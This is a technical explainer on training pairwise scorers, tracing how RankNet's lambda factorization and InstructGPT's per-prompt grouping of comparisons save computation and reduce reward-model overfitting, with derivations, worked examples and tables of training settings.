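# Grouping All Comparisons from One Query or Prompt When Training Pairwise Scorers

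## How does a model learn to score items from pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise scorer is a machine-learning model that gives each item a numerical score and learns to do this from judgments that one item is better than another. Search engines use pairwise scorers to order web pages, and developers of language models use them to grade responses. In both uses, the comparisons come in groups because several items answer the same query or prompt, and any two of them can be compared. A developer can treat each comparison as a separate training example and mix those from all prompts at random (shuffled training), or keep all the comparisons from one prompt together and train the model on them at once (grouped training).

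Burges recounted in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (2010) that the Microsoft developers of RankNet, a neural network for ordering search results, switched to grouped training to save computation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used grouped training for InstructGPT, a family of language models. They reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that it also stopped overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

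### Search results and ranked responses

*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet and tested it on data from a commercial search engine, with 17,004 queries and up to 1,000 documents per query. For every query, people had rated at least one document on a scale from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). Suppose the query is "night train Vienna Rome", and a rater gives the railway's timetable a 5, a travel blog a 3 and two hotel advertisements a 1 each. The timetable ranks above the other three documents and the blog ranks above the two advertisements, which makes five comparisons. The two advertisements tie. The timetable is not compared with documents from other queries because its rating applies only to this query, and the same page can be excellent for one query and bad for another.

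With language models, the prompt replaces the query and the model's responses replace the documents. In the simplest version, a person chooses between two responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine responses to one prompt. A screenshot of the labeling page shows summaries being sorted into columns from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)".

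A scorer of language-model responses is called a reward model because its score serves as the reward when developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The method of training a scorer on pairwise comparisons came from search, and Stiennon and colleagues credit earlier work on learning to rank for it.

The model learns from pairs but scores each item on its own. Burges and colleagues rejected the alternative, a model that takes in two items and outputs the better one, because evaluating pairs would be far too slow for many applications. A query with 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs but needs only 1,000 scores, and sorting the scores gives a ranking directly.

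### From two scores to a loss

Write $s_i$ and $s_j$ for the scores of two items that answer the same prompt. The scorer turns their difference into a probability that a judge prefers item $i$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving the equation for the difference gives

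$$s_i - s_j = \log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers $i$. A score on its own has no such meaning.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than either application. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its original form, every competitor has a positive strength $\gamma$, and $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Setting $\gamma = e^{s}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives the sigmoid formula.

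In a classical rating of chess players, each player has a separate strength, which the statistician estimates from that player's games. A reward model instead computes each score from the text of the prompt and the response, using the same parameters for everything it scores. It can therefore score responses that weren't in its training data. Because the parameters are shared, learning from one comparison also shifts the scores of other responses, including responses to other prompts.

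The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. Stiennon and colleagues therefore could shift their finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so a separate constant for each prompt would also cancel. As a result, the comparisons alone don't determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another.

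Log odds also add up along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, each comparison has log odds of about 0.405. The model adds these to get log odds of about 0.81 for A beating C, which is a probability of 0.69. It therefore can't represent circular preferences, such as those in rock–paper–scissors. Fang and colleagues quantify this restriction by noting that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model describes all of them with $n-1$ free parameters.

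To train the scorer, a developer needs a measure of how badly it did on each judgment. For a comparison in which the judge preferred item $w$ to item $l$, the pairwise logistic loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to what the judge actually chose. The table works it out for four score differences. Its last column, the push, is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to either score. Training moves the better item's score up and the worse item's score down in proportion to it.

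| Better item's score minus worse item's | Probability given to the judge's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training adjusts the scores strongly when the scorer has the order wrong and weakly when it has the order right, but the adjustment never reaches zero. Burges and colleagues pointed out that no finite scores can make a preference certain. So even on a comparison it already gets right, a scorer can always lower its loss by moving the two scores further apart. If the judgment was a mistake, this makes the scorer more confident in the wrong order.

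Adding up the losses of many comparisons is statistically justified because the scores with the smallest total loss are those that make the observed judgments jointly most probable. Lambert (2026) derives this step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But the joint probability of several judgments equals the product of their separate probabilities only if the judgments are independent. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each preference is independent of the others once the strengths of the items are given (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023).

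### How training proceeds

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, its parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes the scores and uses them to compute the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly on its own. The training program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This change is called an update, and a setting called the learning rate controls its size.

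A batch is the set of examples used in one update, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In an illustration from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch takes 20 updates with 1,000 examples and batches of 50.

In pairwise training, the number of updates per epoch depends on whether each example is a single comparison or a prompt with all its comparisons. For example, 1,000 prompts with four ranked responses each give 6,000 comparisons. If the examples are comparisons, batches of 50 give 120 updates per epoch. If the examples are prompts, batches of 50 give 20 updates, each computed from 300 comparisons. A developer would report either scheme as one epoch of training with a batch size of 50, but the same response may contribute to three separate updates under the first scheme and only one under the second.

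Developers hold back part of the data from training and compute the loss on it, called the validation loss, to check whether the model has learned something general. Early in training, the validation loss usually falls along with the training loss. If it starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting. It may be memorizing particular responses or particular labelers' mistakes, neither of which helps with a new prompt. The usual remedy is to stop training early. Reward models seem to need this sooner than most networks. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for several epochs quickly overfit their reward model and obviously worsened the validation loss, and Lambert describes training for a single epoch as the most common practice.

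### How many comparisons a ranking gives, and what they share

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The ranking implies six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general each of $K$ items pairs with $K-1$ others, and counting this way counts every pair twice, so a ranking without ties yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

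comparisons. Four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Each item appears in $K-1$ of them, so in 3 of the 6 or in 8 of the 36.

Ties reduce the number of usable pairs. The InstructGPT labelers were encouraged to declare ties between responses of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped those pairs. The loss can be larger in search, where many documents get the same rating. Burges and colleagues built artificial data with 50 documents per query and six levels of relevance. Twenty such queries contain 24,500 pairs of documents, and the two documents have different labels in 20,452 of them.

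The comparisons in a group overlap in up to three ways, one of which is always the shared prompt. If the prompt is ambiguous and the labeler misunderstands what its writer meant, every judgment in the group may be less reliable.

Some of the comparisons also share an item. For example, A over B and A over C both involve A. If the labeler skims A and wrongly ranks it last, all three comparisons involving A are reversed and the other three are unchanged. With nine responses, the same mistake would produce eight wrong labels. Search has the same problem when comparisons come from ratings, since an error in one document's rating affects every pair that includes that document.

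When one person ranks all the responses in one sitting, the comparisons all reflect that person's tastes, attention and reading of the instructions that day.

The Bradley–Terry model accounts for only part of this overlap, by giving A the same score in every comparison it enters. Suppose three responses are equally good and a labeler judges each pair independently, choosing at random. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse of all three), so the judgments would form a circle a quarter of the time. A labeler who ranks the responses can never produce a circle, because placing A over B and B over C also places A over C. Comparisons taken from a ranking therefore violate the independence assumption even when the labeler makes no mistakes.

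### Three choices inside "grouping"

Grouped training combines three decisions that a developer could make separately.

Grouping all the comparisons from one prompt lets a program compute each response's score only once. Four responses give six comparisons of two responses each, so a program that handles the comparisons one by one runs the network forward twelve times, while a program that stores the scores runs it four times. For nine responses, the counts are 72 and 9. As long as the parameters stay fixed, and leaving aside any randomness the developer adds during training, both programs get the same scores and the same gradient, so storing the scores only saves computation.

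Another is to apply all the comparisons from a prompt in the same update. A developer could do this without storing scores, by putting all six comparisons in one batch and still running the network twelve times. But reusing stored scores does require a single update, because each update changes the parameters and makes the stored scores out of date. Anyone who spreads a prompt's comparisons over several updates has to score its responses again for each one.

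The last is to set how much each prompt contributes to the total loss. If the developer adds up the losses, a prompt with nine ranked responses contributes 36 terms and a prompt with four contributes 6, so the longer ranking gets six times the weight. Dividing each prompt's sum by its number of comparisons makes the two prompts count equally. Shuffled training could use the same weights by multiplying each comparison's loss by 1/36 if it comes from the longer ranking and by 1/6 if it comes from the shorter one.

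The InstructGPT recipe combines all three, and Lambert presents the common batch and the averaging as one practice that reduces overfitting and keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. A developer who switches from plain shuffled training to that recipe changes the number of updates and the weight of each prompt at once, so either change could explain a better validation loss.

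## How did RankNet make it cheap to train on every pair from a query?

The first version of RankNet, which Burges and colleagues described in 2005, trained on one pair of documents at a time. It ran the network forward on one document, stored the value at every node, and did the same for a second document from the same query. It then computed the loss from the two scores, ran backward through both sets of stored values to get the gradient, and updated the parameters. It repeated all these steps for the next pair, even if that pair included a document it had just scored.

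The training set held 384,314 documents for 11,336 queries, which gave 3,464,289 pairs, or about 34 documents and 306 pairs per query. An average document appeared in 18 pairs, so the network scored it 18 times in every epoch. On a 3 GHz machine, 100 epochs took 1 hour 7 minutes for a one-layer network, which computes a weighted sum of a document's features, and 5 hours 51 minutes for a two-layer network with ten hidden nodes.

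These times were already an improvement on Microsoft's previous system, which needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranker, as Burges recalled in Microsoft Research's *RankNet: A ranking retrospective*. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents per query, so longer lists of results would soon have made training slow again. Burges and colleagues could have trained on fewer pairs, since they had proved that the probabilities for neighboring items in an ordering determine all the others, but the improvement they found keeps every pair.

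### Collecting the terms for each item

Burges, Ragno and Le (2006), in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, showed how to compute the gradient for all of a query's pairs while running the network only a few times per document. The derivation, which Burges set out more fully in 2010, requires only the chain rule and reordering a sum.

Take one comparison in which item $i$ beat item $j$, and let $\theta$ be any one of the network's parameters. The loss $\ell_{ij} = \log(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$ depends on $\theta$ only through the two scores, so

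$$\frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_i}\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_j}\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \theta}.$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to each score gives the same quantity with opposite signs:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_i} = -\rho_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial s_j} = +\rho_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } \rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_i - s_j}}.$$

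This $\rho_{ij}$ is the push from the earlier table of losses. (Burges's version of the sigmoid also has an adjustable slope, which is 1 here.) The gradient for the pair is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial \theta} = -\rho_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

In this product, $\partial s_i / \partial \theta$ takes far more computation than $\rho_{ij}$. Computing $\rho_{ij}$ takes one exponential and a few arithmetic operations on two numbers. Computing $\partial s_i / \partial \theta$ takes a backward pass through the network to find one derivative for every parameter. RankNet's two-layer network read 569 features per document and had 5,711 parameters. However, $\partial s_i / \partial \theta$ does not depend on item $j$, so as long as the parameters stay fixed, the program only has to compute it once for all the comparisons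 that include item $i$.

With four items ranked A, B, C, D, the sum over all six comparisons contains $\partial s_A / \partial \theta$ three times, with the coefficients $-\rho_{AB}$, $-\rho_{AC}$ and $-\rho_{AD}$. It also contains $\partial s_B / \partial \theta$ three times, with $+\rho_{AB}$ from the comparison that B lost and $-\rho_{BC}$ and $-\rho_{BD}$ from the two that it won. Collecting the terms in this way for every item gives the gradient of the group's total loss $L$:

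$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \lambda_i = \sum_{j \text{ beat } i} \rho_{ji} \; - \sum_{j \text{ lost to } i} \rho_{ij}.$$

The number $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is the derivative of the total loss with respect to item $i$'s score. It combines everything that item $i$'s comparisons contribute to the update. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative λ raises the item's score and a positive λ lowers it. The 2006 paper defines λ with the opposite sign, but in 2010 Burges used the one given here.

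The formula is exact and doesn't depend on the logistic loss. Burges, Ragno and Le pointed out that the method works for any ranker trained by gradient descent on a pairwise loss. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh derived the same regrouping for a general pairwise loss, which covers the logistic, hinge and quadratic losses, in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010).

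The comparisons also don't have to come from a ranking. Burges noted that a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three scores are equal, each item gets a push of one half upward from the comparison it won and one half downward from the one it lost, so all three λs are zero and the update does not change the parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose a labeler has ranked A, B, C and D in that order, and the untrained scorer gives all four a score of 0. Every push is then 0.5. A won three comparisons, so its λ is −1.5. B won two and lost one, so its λ is −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. Similarly, C's λ is 0.5 and D's is 1.5.

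To see what these numbers do to a parameter, take the simplest possible scorer, which multiplies one feature $x$ of each item by one parameter $\theta$. Its derivative $\partial s / \partial \theta$ is just $x$. Let the feature be 3 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, and let $\theta$ start at 0. The factorized gradient is

$$(-1.5)(3) + (-0.5)(1) + (0.5)(2) + (1.5)(0) = -4.$$

Handling the pairs one by one at the same value of $\theta$ means adding six differences between features and multiplying by −0.5:

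$$-0.5\,\big[(3-1) + (3-2) + (3-0) + (1-2) + (1-0) + (2-0)\big] = -4.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the update sets $\theta$ to 0.4 and the scores become 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0. The scorer now ranks A first and D last, but it puts B and C in the wrong order because, with only this feature, it can't raise A over B without also raising C over B.

When the scores are unequal, the λs depend on how wrong the scorer is about each comparison. Suppose it gives A a score of 0, B a 2, C a 1 and D a −1, which puts A, the best item, in third place.

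| Comparison | Winner's score minus loser's | Push |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | −2 | 0.88 |
| A over C | −1 | 0.73 |
| A over D | 1 | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.27 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.05 |
| C over D | 2 | 0.12 |

Adding the pushes for each item gives λs of −1.88 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.88 for C and 0.44 for D. Training therefore lowers B's score, although B is the second-best item and won two of its three comparisons. Those wins contribute little because B already scores well above C and D, while its loss to A contributes a lot because B scores higher than A. D, the worst item, gets the smallest push because its score is already the lowest.

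Both sets of λs sum to zero, as they always do, because each comparison adds the same amount to one item's λ that it subtracts from another's. Burges, Ragno and Le compared the λs to forces on a set of masses, with each pair obeying Newton's third law. If the forces didn't balance, the average score would drift up or down. Every score has derivative 1 with respect to a parameter that adds a constant to all of them, so that parameter's gradient is the sum of the λs, which is zero. Comparisons therefore never change this parameter, which corresponds to the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry model.

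### The order of the computation

To use the factorization, a program has to finish scoring before it starts computing gradients, because each λ depends on the scores of all the items that the item met. Burges, Ragno and Le gave the procedure for one query as follows:

1. Run the network forward on each of the $K$ items and keep the scores.
2. Compute the push for every comparison from the scores alone, and add it to the λ of one item and subtract it from the λ of the other.
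3. Run the network forward on each item again, then backward, and multiply the item's gradient by its λ.
4. Add up the results and update the parameters once.

LambdaRank, which the 2006 paper introduced, follows the same steps but sorts the documents after scoring them and multiplies each push by how much swapping the two documents would change the quality of the ranking.

Step 3 repeats the forward pass because a backward pass needs the value at every node of the network for that item, and the program as described keeps only the final score from step 1. Burges, Ragno and Le noted in a footnote that storing the node values would avoid the repetition, but they didn't test this. Storing them would save time but use more memory, since the node values of a large network take up far more room than a score.

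Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, used the same sequence of steps to save memory. They were training a network to represent questions and text passages as vectors, so that a question's vector lies close to that of the passage that answers it. The loss for each question depends on all the passages in the batch, much as a λ depends on all the scores in the group. Their graphics card could hold only eight examples at a time, so they ran the network forward without keeping node values, computed and stored the derivative of the loss with respect to each vector, and then ran the network forward and backward again on a few examples at a time. This produced the same update as processing a batch of 128 at once and added about 20% to the running time. The model they trained on one consumer card matched the accuracy of a reference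 model trained on eight professional cards.

Gao and colleagues also tried saving memory by splitting the batch into small pieces, computing a separate loss for each and adding up the gradients. Accuracy fell because each question was then compared only with the passages in its own piece. A pairwise scorer would lose comparisons in the same way. Splitting nine ranked responses into three sets of three and computing the loss within each set would use only 9 of the 36 comparisons. Computing the λs first keeps every comparison while still letting the backward passes run one item at a time.

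Programmers today rarely have to write out the formula for λ, because standard neural network software applies the chain rule automatically. If the program scores each item once and computes all the pairwise losses from those scores, the software adds up the derivatives at each score, which gives the λs, before going back through the network.

The table compares the work for one query with $K$ items and no ties, and gives the numbers for $K = 26$ as an example. A pass means running the network on one item.

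| Work for one query | Pair by pair | With the factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | $K(K-1)$ = 650 | $2K$ = 52, or $K$ = 26 with stored node values |
| Backward passes | $K(K-1)$ = 650 | $K$ = 26 |
| Pushes to compute | $K(K-1)/2$ = 325 | $K(K-1)/2$ = 325 |
| Updates | 325, or 1 if the program adds up the gradients first | 1 |

Each item enters $K-1$ comparisons, so a program that handles pairs separately needs $K-1$ times as many passes as one that visits each item once. Repeating the forward passes halves this advantage for forward passes. Ties also reduce the advantage. In the 2005 training data, the ratio of passes was 18, whereas a query of average length would give 33 without ties.

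### The work that stays quadratic

There are still $K(K-1)/2$ pushes to compute, but the factorization moves this quadratic work out of the network. Each push then takes only a little arithmetic on two known scores.

Tran and colleagues give the amount of computation for a query with $N$ documents as $N^2 + NF$, where $F$ is the number of features, which for the simple linear scorers in their experiments is also the number of parameters. Their data came from a Yahoo! ranking competition, with about 24 documents per query and 519 features. That makes $N^2$ roughly 560 and $NF$ roughly 12,300, so the pairwise arithmetic adds little. Visiting the features again for every pair would take on the order of $N^2F$ operations, or about 290,000. By these counts, which ignore constant factors, the quadratic part starts to matter when a query has about as many documents as the scorer has parameters.

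For a language model, that point is far away. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) describes a scorer for chatbot conversations, built on the language model BERT. Any two conversations could be compared, so the whole training set formed a single group. The study started from 3,608 conversations, enough for about 6.5 million pairs. The researchers used LambdaRank's factorization, which made the number of passes through BERT grow with the number of conversations instead of the number of pairs. They described the time for computing the λs as negligible because that stage doesn't involve the network.

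With some other losses, even the sum over pairs can be made cheaper. Rust and Hocking (2023), in *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification*, considered data with just two labels, positive and negative, in which every positive example forms a pair with every negative one. With the square loss, a pair costs $(m - s_j + x)^2$, where $s_j$ is the positive example's score, $x$ the negative example's score and $m$ a margin that the developer chooses. For a given $x$, the sum over all positive examples is

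$$\sum_j (m - s_j + x)^2 = a x^2 + b x + c,$$

with $a$ equal to the number of positive examples, $b = \sum_j 2(m - s_j)$ and $c = \sum_j (m - s_j)^2$. The program computes the three coefficients once and then evaluates one short formula per negative example, so the time grows linearly with the number of examples. The squared hinge loss ignores pairs that the scorer already separates by more than the margin. It requires sorting the scores first, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ examples. Rust and Hocking don't extend the method to the logistic loss, which doesn't expand into a few coefficients like this. RankNet and the reward models that use its loss therefore keep their quadratic sum, though with a few dozen items per query nobody would notice it.

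### How much time it saved

Burges, Ragno and Le timed the old and new versions of RankNet on 1,000 queries from a commercial search engine. The queries came from a data set with an average of 26.1 documents per query and 367 features per document. The new version was 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times for a two-layer network.

Both figures are well below the 25-fold reduction in backward passes shown in the table for 26 items without ties. Ties reduce the possible gain, and the new version ran every forward pass twice. The larger gain for the two-layer network makes sense, because each pass through a bigger network takes more computation while the arithmetic on the scores takes the same amount.

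They then used artificial data to measure how the time per epoch grows as the number of documents increases from 4,000 to 512,000. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, quadratic growth follows a line of slope 2 and linear growth a line of slope 1. The old version had a slope of 1.943 and the new one 1.185, so doubling the number of documents multiplied the training time by about 3.8 in the old version and about 2.3 in the new one. Over the whole range, a 128-fold increase in documents, the time grew by a factor of roughly 12,400 in the old version and roughly 310 in the new one.

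The paper describes the range as the number of documents per query, but it is probably the total over many queries. A single query with 512,000 documents has about 131 billion pairs. Every epoch on the chart takes less than 20 minutes, and even 20 minutes would allow only around 20 clock cycles per pair. The slopes mean the same thing either way, provided the number of queries stayed fixed.

Burges, Ragno and Le attributed the old version's slope of slightly less than 2 to RankNet's use of only pairs with different labels. That can't be the whole explanation if the share of such pairs stays constant, because a constant share lowers the line without changing its slope. Work that grows with the number of documents rather than the number of pairs, such as reading the data, may also have contributed. The new version's slope of slightly more than 1 is to be expected, because some pairwise arithmetic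 remains.

### Fewer updates without the factorization

The new version ran the network fewer times than the original RankNet and updated the parameters once per query rather than once per pair. To separate the effects of these two changes, Burges, Ragno and Le also ran the old pair-by-pair program with a single update per query. It took almost the same time as the program that updated after every pair. Computing the gradient is the slow part, so a program that still runs the network on both members of every pair saves almost no time by delaying the update. Burges repeated in 2010 that the speedup came from the factorization, not from updating less often.

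In the same test, the program converged similarly, measured by epoch, whether it updated after every pair or after every query. This is somewhat surprising, because a query with 26 documents and no ties would go from 325 updates to one, and Burges, Ragno and Le had noted that frequent updates usually make neural networks converge faster.

A small learning rate would account for the result. Let $g_k(\theta)$ be the gradient for the query's $k$-th pair when the parameters are $\theta$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Updating after each of $M$ pairs changes the parameters by

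$$-\eta \big[\, g_1(\theta_0) + g_2(\theta_1) + \dots + g_M(\theta_{M-1}) \,\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ are the parameters after each update. The grouped version uses $\theta_0$ in every term. If $\eta$ is small enough that the parameters barely move within one query, the two sums are nearly equal, and one large step ends up almost where the many small steps would have. Burges gave typical learning rates of 0.001 to 0.00001. The argument also relies on adding up the losses of a query's pairs, because dividing by the number of pairs would make the single step much smaller.

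The finding on convergence is weak evidence, though. It is half a sentence in parentheses, with no figures, and it concerns small networks. It also may not apply to training that shuffles together pairs from different queries. The Microsoft Research retrospective describes the original program as going through the queries and, within each query, through its pairs. If the program kept to that order, both methods that Burges, Ragno and Le compared handled all of one query's pairs before moving to the next query.

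### Speed and overfitting

In the retrospective, Burges called the faster training an "added bonus" of the work on LambdaRank. He considered training speed perhaps the most important technical lesson of the decade, since it allows more experiments and larger data sets. The RankNet developers don't mention overfitting in any of their accounts as a reason to process a query's pairs together.

The 2005 results suggest that there was little overfitting. Burges and colleagues measured ranking quality by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score between 0 and 1 that rises most when highly relevant documents are placed near the top. The one-layer network scored 0.479 on its training queries and 0.477 on new ones, while the two-layer network scored 0.500 and 0.488. The networks that did best on the validation data came from epochs 20 and 22, by which time an average document had contributed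 to more than 350 separate updates.

So pair-by-pair training can reuse the same items hundreds of times without much harm, at least in a network with a few thousand parameters and a fixed list of input features. Such a network has little capacity to memorize 384,314 documents, while a reward model with billions of parameters that takes the full text of each response as input has far more.

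## What did InstructGPT do with the comparisons from one prompt, and what did it report?

In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons one pair at a time. A labeler first read two summaries without the Reddit post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeler then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The training loss used only which summary the labeler preferred. Labelers spent thousands of hours producing the 64,832 comparisons.

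Ouyang and colleagues switched to rankings of four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster. Judging all six pairs among four responses separately would mean reading twelve responses, while ranking them requires reading only four. The actual reduction in reading is smaller, since a labeler ranking nine long answers will probably reread some. The InstructGPT labelers also rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the set. Usually only one labeler judged each set, to limit costs.

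Customers wrote 26,584 of the reward model's 33,207 training prompts, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. Ranking four responses to every prompt would give about 199,000 comparisons, and ranking nine would give about 1.2 million, though ties reduce both numbers. Ouyang and colleagues described the number of pairs as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts, which suggests several hundred thousand.

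### Overfitting, forward passes and validation results

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one data set, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They attributed this to the comparisons being "very correlated within each labeling task". They then grouped all the comparisons from each prompt into a single batch element.

The InstructGPT paper reported that grouping takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass per response. It also reported that the model no longer overfit and therefore achieved "much improved validation accuracy and log loss".

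Grouping saves more forward passes than InstructGPT reported. For shuffled training, InstructGPT counted one pass per comparison, but scoring both responses takes two. Grouping the comparisons among $K$ responses therefore reduces the number of passes by a factor of $K-1$, as in RankNet. For nine responses that is a factor of eight, while InstructGPT's count gives four. That count is correct only if running the model on two responses side by side counts as one pass.

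InstructGPT observed the overfitting and the better validation results in experiments. Validation accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Log loss is the average pairwise logistic loss on those comparisons. In the worked example for RankNet, one update gave A, B, C and D scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0. These scores put five of the six comparisons in the right order, so the accuracy is 83%. The six losses add up to 2.94, so the log loss is 0.49, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score.

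Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so log loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model puts 70% of comparisons in the right order. Its log loss is 0.61 if the two scores always differ by 1, but 1.22 if they always differ by 4, which is worse than giving every response the same score. An overfit reward model could therefore become overconfident while ranking responses as well as before. Since Ouyang and colleagues reported that grouping improved both measures, their shuffled model must also have put more comparisons in the wrong order than the grouped model did.

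InstructGPT split its data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training set and the validation set. This helps detect overfitting. Splitting the comparisons at random would have put many of the same responses in both sets, in different pairs, and a model that had memorized those responses could have scored well on the validation set.

### How often the model trains on a response

In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues attributed the overfitting to repeated updates on the same responses. If every comparison is a separate example, each response can contribute to $K-1$ updates, one for each comparison that includes it. Since the reward model tends to overfit after a single epoch, they reasoned that repeating data within an epoch also causes overfitting.

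Two comparisons that share a response could land in the same batch, which would reduce the number of separate updates. This would rarely happen with hundreds of thousands of comparisons and only 64 in a batch. The prompt's text recurs even more often than each response because it is part of every comparison in the group, so it would contribute to as many as 6 updates for a ranking of four responses and 36 for a ranking of nine.

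The footnote and the main text give different explanations. Grouping removes the repetition within an epoch, but the comparisons in a group are as correlated as before.

### The loss formula

Ouyang and colleagues gave the reward model's loss as

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $E$ is the average over the comparisons in the data set $D$. Apart from the factor in front, the formula is the average pairwise logistic loss. With two responses per prompt, the factor is 1 and the formula is the one Stiennon and colleagues used.

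The formula doesn't make sense as written when rankings have different lengths, because the factor $1/\binom{K}{2}$ stands outside the average, where $K$ has no single value. If every prompt had the same number of responses, the factor would have almost no effect. It would divide the whole loss, and therefore all the gradients, by a constant, such as 6 when $K = 4$. The InstructGPT developers trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps would be nearly unchanged.

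The factor does have an effect if it goes inside the average, so that the loss for each comparison is divided by the number of comparisons from the same prompt. Up to a constant, this gives

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{\binom{K_x}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)\in G_x} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $K_x$ is the number of responses to prompt $x$, and $G_x$ is its group of comparisons. This is a mean within each prompt, followed by a mean over prompts. It is probably what Ouyang and colleagues intended, because it fits their description of each prompt as one batch element. It gives every prompt the same weight.

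When all scores are equal, the best of $K$ responses has won $K-1$ comparisons with a push of one half each, so its λ under the sum is $-(K-1)/2$. The mean divides this by the number of comparisons, $K(K-1)/2$, which leaves $-1/K$. Going from four responses to nine changes the top response's λ from −1.5 to −4 under the sum, and from −0.25 to −0.11 under the mean. A top response from a longer ranking therefore gets a larger push under the sum and a smaller one under the mean.

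Ouyang and colleagues didn't specify whether they counted ties when averaging a prompt's loss. Suppose a labeler ranks two of four responses as tied for best and the other two as tied for worst. Dropping the ties leaves four comparisons. If the program divides their total loss by 4, the prompt keeps its full weight, but if it divides by 6, as the formula implies, the prompt has only two-thirds the weight of one without ties.

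### Training settings

The table compares the settings for InstructGPT's reward model with those for the largest reward model in the summarization project's main results. The last row follows from the others.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| Responses judged at a time | 2 | 4 to 9 |
| Data | 64,832 comparisons | 33,207 prompts |
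| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Initial learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch | 64 comparisons | 64 prompts, with at most 2,304 comparisons |
| Updates | about 1,000 | about 520 |

A batch would reach the limit of 2,304 comparisons (64 times 36) only if every prompt had nine responses and no ties. Both projects used Adam and gradually lowered the learning rate.

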